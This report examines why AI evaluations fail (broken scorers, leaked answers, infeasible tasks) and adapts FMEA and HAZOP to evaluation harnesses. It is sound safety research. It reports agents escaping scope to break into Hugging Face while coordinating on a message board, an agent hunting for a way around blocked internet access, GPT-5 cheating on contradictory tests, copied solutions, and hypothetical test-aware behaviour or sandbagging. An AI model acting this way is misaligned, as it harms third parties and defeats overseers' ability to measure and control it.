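Nguyen ran one unchanged agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, solved 10 every time, and had mixed results on the other 35. A slightly better or worse agent would probably differ mainly on those 35. The grading was sound. In a simple known-answer test, where the correct result is known beforehand, it accepted a correct fix and rejected an empty one on every task.

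In Trashchenkov's results, the two strongest agents both averaged 0.973 out of 1 on the public tasks, so close to the ceiling that the benchmark could hardly distinguish them. The same tasks separated four cheaper models quite well, with averages from 0.66 to 0.93. A test that distinguishes a weak model from a strong one can therefore be useless for comparing two strong ones.

In the break-in test, the practice networks might be much better defended than the hospitals and small firms that criminals attack. A model that could do real damage and a harmless one would then both score about zero, so the likelihood ratio of a zero would be close to 1. The developer would see only a reassuringly low number. Checking the results task by task, the developer would find that every model fails everywhere, but not why. The networks may be too hard, the scorer may be broken, or the tasks may be infeasible,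 meaning nobody could complete them by permitted means.

### Models that know the answers or recognise the test

Developers train models on large amounts of public text and code, which can include the test problems and their solutions. To find out how much this affected SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three others over 15 turns per problem: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For some problems, each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem word for word. Gemini did so for one problem after receiving only its identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks, then reviewed them by hand.

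A model that saw relevant material in training can pass a problem even when the scorer is faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't mention, and in its reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. A model that had never seen the project's release notes would probably have failed, even if it was better at programming. People welcome the higher score because it looks like real progress.

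An agent with internet access can also find answers during the test. Shao and colleagues used an AI judge to audit 494 passing runs on Frontier Science, a set of research problems. The judge rated 67% of the scores misleading, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. In a comparison on the same tasks, scores were 0.447 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) without access to the source. When people checked 53 of the judge's verdicts, they found that it had missed 9 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 legitimate ones, so the true share of misleading scores may be somewhat higher.

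A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a test measures whether an agent breaks rules to finish a job, and the agent follows the rules only when it can tell that the job is a test. An agent that always follows the rules would produce the same transcripts, so a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two, even though the harness and scorer were working correctly. A model could in principle also fail a capability test on purpose, and its transcripts might look like those of a model without the skill.

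The benchmark audits show only part of this mechanism. In one published piece of reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that hidden tests would check its work. In a run that Shao and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a program for a game in which programs fight each other. It worked out that its entry would face the same opponent for 100 rounds, with stored data carrying over, and wrote an entry that used the early rounds to learn which strategy won. Both models used what they knew about the test to score higher, but neither case shows a model behaving better because it thinks someone is watching.

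### How common the faults are

Audits of four well-known benchmarks found faults in a sizeable share of tasks.

| Benchmark | Date of audit or correction | Tasks | Tasks with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 | 500, of which 138 audited | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | July 2026 | 731 | 200 in one review (27.4%), 249 in another (34.1%) |
| FrontierMath | June 2026 | 350 | 42% |
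| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Undated | 89 | 28 (31%) |

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. The other 362 may include more, since tests that accept incorrect solutions would make a problem look easy and keep it out of the audit. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that were a matter of choice, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the description. At least six engineers reviewed each audited problem.

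SWE-bench Verified is a filtered subset of the original SWE-bench. In 2024, three experts independently checked each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems for these same defects, and OpenAI kept 500. The reviewers still missed these defects dozens of times.

OpenAI then advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice about five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two separate reviews of the 286 public tasks, out of 731, that an automatic filter had flagged. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five engineers examined each task. The engineers were more critical, especially of tests that let incomplete work pass. They named this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter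 had not flagged.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update a month later addressed errors in 42% of them. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which matches that percentage.

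The Terminal-Bench figure comes from Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, who looked for faults in instructions, scorers and test environments.

These percentages don't estimate how often evaluations in general are faulty. The auditors chose famous, difficult benchmarks and used different definitions of a fault. OpenAI also had an interest in the results, because its models lose points when a scorer rejects correct work, and it supports FrontierMath. Still, the audited benchmarks are public and many people have studied them. A developer's private test of dangerous skills gets much less outside attention, and there is little reason to assume it has fewer faults.

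### Biased scores and empty scores

Most of these faults bias scores, but a higher score is still evidence of a better model. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the agents stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). FrontierMath scores also rose after corrections, while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a secondary account.

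A biased score can cause a bad decision when the decision depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold for strict safeguards is 20 successes out of 100 in the break-in test. A model that succeeds 25 times should get strict safeguards, but if the scorer rejects three in ten correct solutions, the recorded score will be about 17 or 18 and the model will get ordinary ones. A developer who knows the size of the bias can correct for it by lowering the threshold to 14. If the scorer rejects every correct solution, all models score zero and no threshold can distinguish between them.

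The same fault can bias scores for one group of models and make them uninformative for another. When SWE-bench Verified came out in 2024, its faulty problems lowered most scores a little. By early 2026, the best model solved 80.9% of the set. If about 16% of the problems are practically impossible for a model that hasn't seen the answers, such a model can score at most about 84%. Above that level, a higher score mainly reflects knowledge of the hidden tests. The benchmark can still distinguish weak models from strong ones, but it now provides much less information about the models that developers most want to compare.

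An average can also hide faults in opposite directions. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, which means the model failed about 144 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI's more lenient review counted 200 broken tasks, so the model must have passed at least 56 of them. Some of those tasks may have had tests that accepted incomplete work, and the model may have guessed or remembered what others required. The total looks like a normal score for a strong model, even though many of the individual results don't show whether it could do the task.

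### Bajaj's "evaluation blindness"

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) defines a measurement as blind to a class of failure if it returns values indistinguishable from those of a healthy system while the system is failing, and no other signal reveals the discrepancy. Bajaj formalizes this with a function δ(s, M), where s is the system's state and M is the set of all measurements in use. The function equals 1 if at least one measurement falls outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise. A failing system with δ = 0 is evaluation-blind.

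The condition about indistinguishable values is close to a likelihood ratio of 1, except that the hypothesis is "the system is failing" instead of "the model has the capability". The condition about other signals is a useful addition because it applies to a set of checks together. For example, a broken scorer does less damage if somebody also reads the transcripts.

Bajaj also distinguishes two kinds of blindness by their remedies. Blindness is incidental when the available data would reveal the failure but nobody has set up the check. It is structural when no check on the available data would reveal the failure, so people need a new source of information. The boundary isn't always clear. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a programming error in TRL, a widely used library for training language models, which distorted training while the usual curves looked normal. A contributor found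 the error by comparing the code with a published specification. But Bajaj also lists auditing the ratios that the code computes as a way to detect the error, which would make the blindness incidental.

To find out how common silent failures are, Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court records, regulators, company reports, academic papers and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no alert fired, and people discovered the failure through an audit, manual review or complaint. The figure has several weaknesses.

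The 53% is a share of the 36 failures that people eventually found, so the share of all failures that are silent could well be higher. Bajaj acknowledges that the sample favours severe incidents and believes that failures of evaluation are heavily underreported.

One of the taxonomy's six classes, "Evaluation", consists of failures in the measuring equipment itself. Every failure in this class is silent by Bajaj's definition. Without its five incidents, 14 of the remaining 31 are silent, or 45%. The paper's abstract instead names "Operational" as the class that is silent by definition, but the main text describes operational failures as usually delayed.

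No public incident qualified for the "Operational" class, which covers problems such as missing alerts and missing emergency instructions. Bajaj filled it with six synthetic cases, composites of patterns from companies, and added eight more to other classes. Because Bajaj constructed these 14 cases, they can't confirm how often something happens in the world. The paper leaves them out of the main figure but argues that including them, which gives 52%, confirms the result.

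The labels rest mostly on one person's judgment. A second engineer sorted 20 incidents into the same classes as Bajaj, but had only the class definitions to work from, so their agreement doesn't cover which incidents were silent. The "silent" label can be debatable. The paper opens with a lawyer who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and presents this as a failure that no check revealed, but the data labels the same case "delayed".

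The taxonomy is more useful than the percentage. Bajaj based its classes on the layers of a deployed system, from the model to the people who operate it, and looked for incidents afterwards. So the taxonomy includes an "Operational" class even though it has no public incident as an example.

### Whether an uninformative test is a hazard

One could object that these conditions don't belong in a list of hazards. A broken scorer, for example, can't hurt anybody. Any danger lies in the model, which would be just as capable if nobody had tested it. On this view, the fault is a gap in the developer's knowledge, and a list that included every such gap would never end.

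Developers choose safeguards based on evaluation results. OpenAI states that its evaluations inform deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks from its models, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case that a system is safe. It gives no example of a safeguard that went wrong for this reason, so its statement shows that a misleading score can lead to a bad decision, but not that this has ever caused harm.

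In the break-in example, suppose the developer will accept ordinary safeguards only if the chance of dangerous skill is 10% or less. Without a test, it would keep its original estimate of 20% and apply strict safeguards. If it trusts the test, a negative result lowers the estimate to 5%, and it relaxes the safeguards. But if the test is broken, the right estimate is still 20%, and the developer would have been better off without the test. Once the developer puts the chance that the test is broken above about 29%, a negative result no longer lowers the estimate to 10%.

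The objection does hold for scores that nobody acts on. If a company uses a benchmark only to advertise a model's coding skills, a broken scorer misleads customers but doesn't weaken any safeguard. The fault also doesn't matter if the developer would apply the strict safeguards whatever the result. The same fault can therefore be a hazard in one organisation but only a nuisance in another, so an analyst has to find out who uses the score and what they would do differently if it changed.

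Much of the remaining disagreement is about where to draw the system's boundary. The scorer lies outside the system if the system is only the model, but if it also includes the developer and the tests that guide the developer's decisions, then a choice of safeguards that no longer depends on the model's ability is a state of the system that fits the definition of a hazard. Following Leveson and Thomas's distinction between hazards and causes, the taxonomy would list "safeguards chosen from a score that doesn't depend on ability" as the hazard, with broken scorers, rendering traps and leaked answers below it as causes. The list would then have room for causes that nobody has met yet, while still giving engineers specific faults to look for.

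## Impossible tasks: a condition recorded only after an accident

Models normally score zero on an infeasible task, and people rarely investigate because they expect some failures on a hard test. One exception is ExploitGym, which tests whether AI agents can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI counted the tasks that no model had ever solved, but published the count only after agents taking the test had caused an accident.

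### How the condition got into the test

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks built from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and 193 in the Linux kernel. In each task, an agent receives the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must use that flaw to run code without authorisation, and prove it by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. An attempt counts as a failure if the agent gets the flag by exploiting a different flaw.

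Not every flaw allows such an attack, and some may only let an attacker crash the program. The builders checked that the inputs triggered the flaws, which doesn't show that anyone could exploit them. Some of the kernel flaws came with a working attack, but many other tasks had no known solution. Wang, Schiller and colleagues point out one advantage of this, which is that models can't memorise solutions nobody has published. It also means nobody could run a known-answer test on those tasks.

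The condition was therefore on record in May 2026, two months before the accident. The paper's limitations section mentions that some failures may come from flaws no one can exploit, but doesn't estimate how many or list the tasks.

The scores didn't show which tasks were impossible either. The best agent solved 157 tasks within the two-hour limit, and agents solved 239 across all the experiments. The other 659 could include hard tasks, infeasible tasks and tasks that models had refused. Two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often stopped early because they judged a flaw unexploitable. When they were right, stopping was the best available answer, but it scored zero, the same as giving up too soon.

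### The ratio of 47

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym left their approved scope and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board.

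OpenAI also followed up the warning about infeasible tasks. In its evaluations, no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, turns these figures into a ratio. Suppose the agents discussed D different tasks:

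share of never-solved tasks discussed = 0.93 × D ÷ 198

share of solved tasks discussed = 0.07 × D ÷ 700

ratio = (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

D cancels out, so the ratio doesn't depend on how many tasks the agents discussed. If they discussed 100, for example, these would include 93 of the 198 never-solved tasks (47%) and 7 of the 700 others (1%). Because 93% is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51.

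The calculation assumes that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks and that the 93% counts each task once. If it counts mentions instead, the result is still 47, but it is a ratio of mentions per task, and a few heavily discussed tasks could account for most of it.

The ratio isn't a rate per attempt. An agent that solves its task can submit the answer and stop, while one that can't may keep trying until its budget runs out, which gives it many more chances to find the board. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed. Bouke reads OpenAI's graph as showing almost no participation at the three lowest settings and about 7% at the highest. Some of the difference between solved and unsolved tasks may therefore come from the length of the runs. OpenAI hasn't published the attempt counts needed to separate the effect of run length from any effect of the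 task itself.

The figures of 198 and 93% also come only from OpenAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to investigate the same event. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

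### How many tasks were impossible

Neither OpenAI nor METR established how many tasks were impossible. OpenAI reports only how many remained unsolved. METR cites the test developers' estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, which would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks.

*Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post that METR links to, reports an estimate, emailed by the developers, that 60–70% of the tasks were solvable. The two ranges agree because both come from the developers, so neither confirms the other. The estimate is for the standard setup, in which the usual security defences are switched off. Switching them on would probably have made more tasks impossible, and the blogger didn't know whether OpenAI had done so.

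Neither "never solved" nor "impossible" implies the other. A task that no model has solved may just be very hard. In one ExploitGym task, the supplied input caused only a harmless error in the normal version of the program, but GPT-5.4 turned the flaw into a working attack. Before that run, someone could reasonably have called the task infeasible.

A task may also be impossible to solve by permitted means even if a correct answer is on record. In experiments by the test's developers, GPT-5.5 retrieved the flag in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it had not exploited the intended flaw. The developers used AI judges to read the transcripts and reject such solutions. METR found that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. In some of OpenAI's 700 solved tasks, models may therefore have used prohibited means.

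Even if all 198 never-solved tasks were impossible, the 700 would have to include another 70 to 160 impossible tasks for the developers' estimate to be right. The ratio of 47 therefore compares unsolved tasks with solved ones, and the ratio for infeasible and feasible tasks could be higher or lower. To find that ratio, somebody would have to examine each task. METR describes an agent that did this for its own task and concluded that no attack was possible because the program discarded everything the flaw produced. Unlike a score of zero, that conclusion comes with an argument an expert could check.

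### The same test in a sealed environment

The infeasible tasks would have been in the test even if the agents had been unable to leave their environment. Bouke's model of an agent's run shows why there might then have been no incident. At each attempt:

chance of an effect outside the approved scope = chance that the agent tries × chance that the environment lets it succeed

In a perfectly sealed environment, no attempt succeeds, so agents have no outside effect however often they try. Bouke cites a study in which one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41% of all runs. A record of only the successful actions would miss half of the runs with an attempt, and in a perfectly sealed environment it would miss all of them.

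Something similar had already happened at OpenAI in May 2026, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online but had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent searched at length for a way around the restriction but failed to reach the internet. OpenAI describes this in its August report as background to the July accident. Without that accident, the public might never have heard of the May incident.

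If the ExploitGym environment had been sealed, OpenAI would probably have received a lower score than the model deserved and had no incident to report. Suppose that 35% of the tasks are impossible and that a developer applies strict safeguards to any model that solves at least half of all the tasks. A model that can solve three-quarters of the rest would score about 49%, just below the threshold. That score would look plausible for a hard test, and the developer would apply the ordinary safeguards.

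The test also didn't check how agents got their answers, which could have pushed the score in the other direction. According to METR, the agents wrongly believed that OpenAI would reject a flag obtained by a shortcut. Any correct flag would have earned full marks, so agents who realised this could have passed infeasible tasks and made the model look stronger than it was. Investigators found this fault, like the infeasible tasks, because the accident had already led them to examine the test.

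### How people classified the event

OpenAI announced the event on 21 July 2026 on a page filed under "Security" and called it a "security incident". The AI Incident Database lists it as Incident 1604, and the title describes OpenAI models compromising Hugging Face's production infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation. The figures on unsolved tasks came out five weeks after the announcement.

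These descriptions are accurate, and a researcher sorting reports would reasonably choose a category such as "escape from a test environment" or "unauthorised access". *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) used the July disclosures to illustrate a taxonomy with five classes: chains of offensive actions, goals that conflict with the test environment's boundaries, exposed credentials and software supplies, lasting remote control, and the speed of automated action. Impossible tasks could be a cause within the class on conflicting goals, but they have no class of their own.

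The choice of category affects what people check next. A team that reads "unauthorised access" will rightly inspect its network controls and passwords, but it has no particular reason to ask whether its tasks can be solved. OpenAI's plan of action has headings for security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response, but none for checking tasks. OpenAI does say that it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem has an intended solution.

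One could argue that impossible tasks are only a background condition. People often ask for impossible things, and a well-behaved agent should say so and stop. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents taking the same test were up to 100 times less likely, or even less likely than that, to compromise infrastructure when they had the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products, so impossible tasks don't make a break-in inevitable.

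That is a good reason not to blame the tasks alone, but a latent condition by definition causes an accident only in combination with something else. There would still be a case for giving infeasible tasks a category without the break-in, because they distort the score even when every agent behaves well, and repairing the network doesn't fix that.

### What 22 incident reports contain

Bouke audited reports, published between January 2025 and September 2026, of 22 incidents in which AI agents caused or attempted an effect outside their approved scope. Six incidents involved tasks that the agents couldn't complete within that scope. For another nine, the reports didn't contain enough information to tell. Three of the other seven involved feasible tasks. Between six and fifteen of the incidents may therefore have involved infeasible tasks.

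Even the six cases differ in how the task became infeasible. In one, the task became impossible when its target expired after 24 hours. In another, the agent broke its own target. In a case from the UK AI Security Institute, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed. That task may have been feasible, but believing a task is impossible could affect an agent's behaviour in the same way as a task that really is.

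A second reader independently judged feasibility in the 22 cases and agreed with the first in only 55% of them. Most disagreements were over whether a report contained enough information to make a judgment. Bouke recommends that future reports state whether the agent could have completed the task within its approved scope, which would settle many of these cases.

Better reports still couldn't show how much infeasible tasks raise the risk, because that requires knowing how often agents faced such tasks and stopped or ran out of time. Those runs don't produce incidents, so they aren't among the 22. In 20 of the incidents, the agent caused an effect outside its scope, and 19 involved an unintended route to the internet, so the sample consists almost entirely of cases in which the barrier failed.

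### Why the option to stop matters

A feasible task gives an agent a legitimate way to finish. Bouke's model treats success, a safe stop and an escape from the approved scope as competing endings. If each has a fixed chance at every attempt, and the agent can continue indefinitely without anyone intervening, then:

chance that the run ends in an escape = escape chance per attempt ÷ sum of the chances of all three endings

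The following figures are invented, and the chance of an escape is 1% per attempt in every row.

| | Success per attempt | Safe stop per attempt | Runs that end in an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible task | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| Infeasible task | 0% | 1% | 50% |
| Infeasible task, agent more willing to stop | 0% | 9% | 10% |

More runs end in an escape in the second row than in the first, even though the agent is no more inclined to escape, because removing the chance of success keeps more runs going. Making it easier to stop reverses most of that increase. Real agents don't have fixed chances, because they learn from failed attempts and may behave differently when their budget is nearly gone, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict a rate.

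The harness also has to let an agent stop. In one of the six incidents with an impossible task, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort, but a configuration error had broken the command. The model tried to give up seven more times. A broken stop command is also a latent condition, since nobody notices it until an agent tries to use it.

### Creating the condition on purpose

Researchers can deliberately create impossible tasks and study them without waiting for an accident. ImpossibleBench, which Bouke describes, contains programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by ignoring the instructions, so its pass rate is the rate at which it cheats. On one set of tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. When it could flag a task for a human instead, the rate fell to 9%.

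The researchers gave the same model the same kind of task with and without a way to ask for help. An incident report can't provide this comparison, because an investigator sees an accident only once and has to guess what would have happened under other conditions. The researchers also built the contradiction into each task, so there is no dispute about whether it could be done.

The reason for the improvement is less certain. Bouke notes that ImpossibleBench didn't record flagged tasks as a separate outcome. GPT-5 may have flagged the tasks it would otherwise have cheated on, or the new option may have changed its approach more generally. Hiding the tests from the model also brought cheating close to zero, but this removes the opportunity to cheat, so it doesn't show that the model became more willing to stop.

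FeasiGen creates infeasible tasks by removing a tool that the agent needs. Bouke reports that across 1,036 such tasks, nine models wrongly continued at rates ranging from 23.5% to 73.9%. An incident database would not include the cases where a model correctly stopped, so nobody could calculate these rates from it.

FeasiGen and ImpossibleBench measure different parts of the problem, and neither estimates how often agents would break into another company's systems. A model that wrongly continues in FeasiGen may only waste time, and one that cheats in ImpossibleBench passes a faulty test but doesn't necessarily affect anything outside it. It may also be easier to notice that a tool is missing than that a flaw can't be exploited, so a model that stops reliably in FeasiGen might still spend days on an impossible ExploitGym task.

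## Analysing parts and deviations: FMEA, HAZOP and hidden failures

Researchers can deliberately build an impossible task only after somebody has thought of it. Engineers who design aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors can't wait for accidents to learn what might go wrong, so they use methods that start from the design. An analyst takes a description of the system and asks how each part could fail. If the system includes a scorer, the analyst examines it as carefully as any other part, even if nobody has ever reported a broken one.

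### Listing how each part can fail

Reliability engineers developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the late 1950s to study malfunctions in military systems. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, the team lists all the ways each component can fail during design and traces each failure through the system to see whether it can lead to a hazardous state. The team then considers how likely and how severe the failure is. A US military standard, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis*, likewise requires the analysis to start early and record "all probable failures in a system".

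Many teams rate each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity measures how bad the effect is, occurrence how often the failure happens, and detection how likely the existing checks are to miss it. On one occurrence scale in a University of Idaho handout, a failure that happens about once in six months gets a 5, and a daily one gets a 10. In FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, a detection rating of 10 means that the existing control can't detect the failure or that there is no control.

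The risk priority number is the product of the three ratings, and teams usually deal with the highest numbers first. The number is only a rough guide, because the ratings are ranks, so a 10 is not twice as bad as a 5.

Here are three rows for the network break-in test, with invented ratings:

| Part | Function | Way to fail | End effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
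| Task file | Sets up a practice network with a real flaw | An automatic update removes the flaw from one network | 10 of the 100 runs can't succeed, so a model near the threshold gets the wrong safeguards | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| Tool connection | Passes on commands and returns full replies | Cuts off replies after a few lines | A skilled model scores like an unskilled one and gets ordinary safeguards | 9 | 4 | 9 | 324 |
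| Scorer | Counts a run as a success if the model submitted the file's contents | Rejects every correct submission | Every model scores zero and gets ordinary safeguards | 9 | 5 | 10 | 450 |

The task file gets a moderate detection rating because testers may notice that every model fails on the same network. There is also a small chance that someone reading transcripts would spot the truncated replies. Nothing in this example checks the scorer, and a harmless model would also get a total of zero.

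Severity depends on how far the analyst follows the effects. The military standard *MIL-STD-1629A* distinguishes a failure's local effect from its effect at the next level up and its end effect. Locally, the broken scorer marks a correct file as wrong. At the next level up, the model's total is zero. The end effect is that the developer releases a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards. The Idaho handout defines its highest severity ratings by injuries and unusable equipment, so an analyst who stopped at the local effect would have no reason to rate the scorer above 1 or 2.

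Similar faults exist in real tests. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traces seven recorded failures, 4.7% of the total, to broken tasks. Some sent agents to search engines that no longer worked, and one was impossible to satisfy. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a benchmark, based on a clinical-records standard, with a tool that returns a message saying a change has been saved when it hasn't. The grader counts this message as evidence that the agent did the work. The maintainers left out the saving step deliberately and documented this, but not where the agent could read it.

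### Where incident history returns

An FMEA can list a fault that nobody has reported, but the fault's occurrence rating may still come from reports. Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain*, a guide for FMEA teams, advises basing the rating on "past field history of similar items", earlier test results and experience with similar systems, without considering how easily anyone could detect the failure.

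Those two pieces of advice conflict for hidden faults. Field history contains only failures that somebody detected, so a fault that deserves a 10 for detection usually has an empty history. If a team takes the empty history to mean that the fault never happens, it scores the fault 1 for occurrence, and the broken scorer's product falls from 450 to 90.

Suppose the same team also rates open internet access, which produces five reports a year and so gets a 6 for occurrence. With a 9 for severity and a 4 for detection, the product is 216. Open access ranks well above the broken scorer, although the scorer would have ranked first if the team had known how often it breaks. The scorer fault is still on the list, which is an improvement on an incident-derived taxonomy, but it may be so far down that nobody gets to it.

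Inspections give a better basis for the rating. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) applied a checklist to ten benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had tasks that didn't properly test the intended ability, and seven had grading that didn't reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. Ten benchmarks are too few for a precise rate, but a team that knew these results would hardly rate such faults as extremely rare. A team with neither inspections nor test results could leave the occurrence column empty and rank faults by severity and detection alone.

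Some AI hazards have no history. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) works through an FMEA example in which a model learns to deceive the people who review it. The paper rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as "low but non-zero" and detection as extremely low. The occurrence rating is a judgment, so a score calculated by multiplying the three ratings also depends on judgment.

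### Guide words for what passes between parts

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines departures from what the designers intended. The process industries have used the method since the 1970s, and IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is the current international standard. A team combines each system parameter, such as temperature or flow, with guide words from a short list. "More" with "temperature" gives "temperature too high", and "reverse" with "flow" gives a liquid flowing backwards. For each deviation that makes sense, the team records causes, consequences, existing safeguards and actions.

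Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, adapted HAZOP to robots, including a wheeled walking frame that helps frail patients stand up. The design requires the robot to be in front of the patient before they stand. An analyst who applies the guide word "no" to this condition can see that a patient might try to stand without the robot there and fall, even if no such fall has been recorded.

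The break-in test has five transfers between prompt and decision. Instructions go to the model, its commands go to the network, replies come back, the submission goes to the scorer, and the score goes to the developer. Guiochet gives eleven guide words adapted from the IEC standard, so a team that applied each word to each transfer would have 55 combinations to consider. The table has one example for each word, with "before" and "after" together.

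| Guide word | Possible deviation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No reply from the network reaches the model | Skilled and unskilled models both fail |
| Less | The harness cuts off replies after a few lines | Models succeed only where the first lines are enough |
| More | Replies are so long that the instructions no longer fit in the model's input | Models fail because they lose track of the task |
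| As well as | The model receives the file's contents along with the task | Skilled and unskilled models both pass |
| Part of | The scorer checks the file's name but not its contents | An empty file passes |
| Reverse | The scorer swaps successes and failures | A skilled model looks weak |
| Other than | The harness tests an older model than the one awaiting release | The score describes the wrong model |
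| Early | The scorer looks for the file before the model has finished | Slow successes count as failures |
| Late | Replies arrive after the harness has stopped waiting | The network seems silent |
| Before, after | The harness resets the network after the model starts, instead of before | Leftovers from an earlier run may help or block the model |

Known faults are easy to fit to guide words afterwards, so the table is weak evidence that a team would have thought of them in time. Studies that compare FMEA results with incident reports are a fairer test of this family of methods.

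The list of benchmark defects in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), compiled for another purpose, offers a partial check on the guide words. Its headings include evaluation scripts, instructions and the test environment. Many of the defects fit a guide word easily. A missing software dependency comes under "no", too little memory under "less", and tests that cover only some of the requirements under "part of". Unhandled randomness, where the same work can get different marks on different runs, doesn't fit any of them well.

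HAZOP depends heavily on the people doing it. Guiochet warns that results become questionable if the system's boundary is vague or the guide words don't suit the field, and that the number of deviations can become unmanageable. HAZOP also lacks a systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field.

HAZOP can also miss problems in tests that work exactly as designed. According to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), the method assumes that problems arise only from deviations from the intended design. If the intention is "run ten tasks and return a score", a test that is far too hard for every model does not deviate from it. But if the intention is "give skilled models higher scores than unskilled ones", the guide word "no" suggests a test in which their scores do not differ. The team therefore has to write down what the score is for before it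 applies any guide words.

### Evident and hidden failures

Airlines use reliability-centred maintenance to decide what to inspect and when. In this method, a function is evident if the crew would notice its loss during normal duties, and hidden if they wouldn't. An engine's fire detector has a hidden function, like a smoke alarm at home. So does the engine's fire extinguisher, since nobody uses it until there is a fire.

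A hidden failure does no direct damage, but it removes the protection against a later failure. Suppose two parts each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing during a flight. The chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000 if both work at takeoff, but 1 in 100 if one has already failed unnoticed. Airlines therefore schedule tests solely to find hidden failures.

To notice a failure, an observer needs to be able to see it and to have a standard for recognising it. A developer reading evaluation results can see every score but has no such standard, because they don't know what the right scores would have been.

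IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, makes a similar distinction. Engineers who apply it sort failures into the four classes that *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* uses: dangerous or safe, and detected or undetected. A dangerous failure stops the system from giving protection when it's needed, and a safe failure errs on the side of caution. The break-in test can have all four:

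| | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | The scorer stops with an error message | The scorer rejects every correct file and returns a low score |
| Safe | The scorer accepts everything, and an alarm flags the 100% score | The scorer accepts some wrong files, so a harmless model gets strict safeguards |

Whether a failure is safe or dangerous depends on what the test is for. A scorer that accepts everything fails safely in a test for dangerous skills, but dangerously in a test of good conduct, where it would pass every model.

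### How long a hidden failure lasts

If a part breaks at random at a constant rate λ and somebody tests it at intervals of T, it spends on average about this share of the time broken and unnoticed:

average share of time failed ≈ λT ÷ 2

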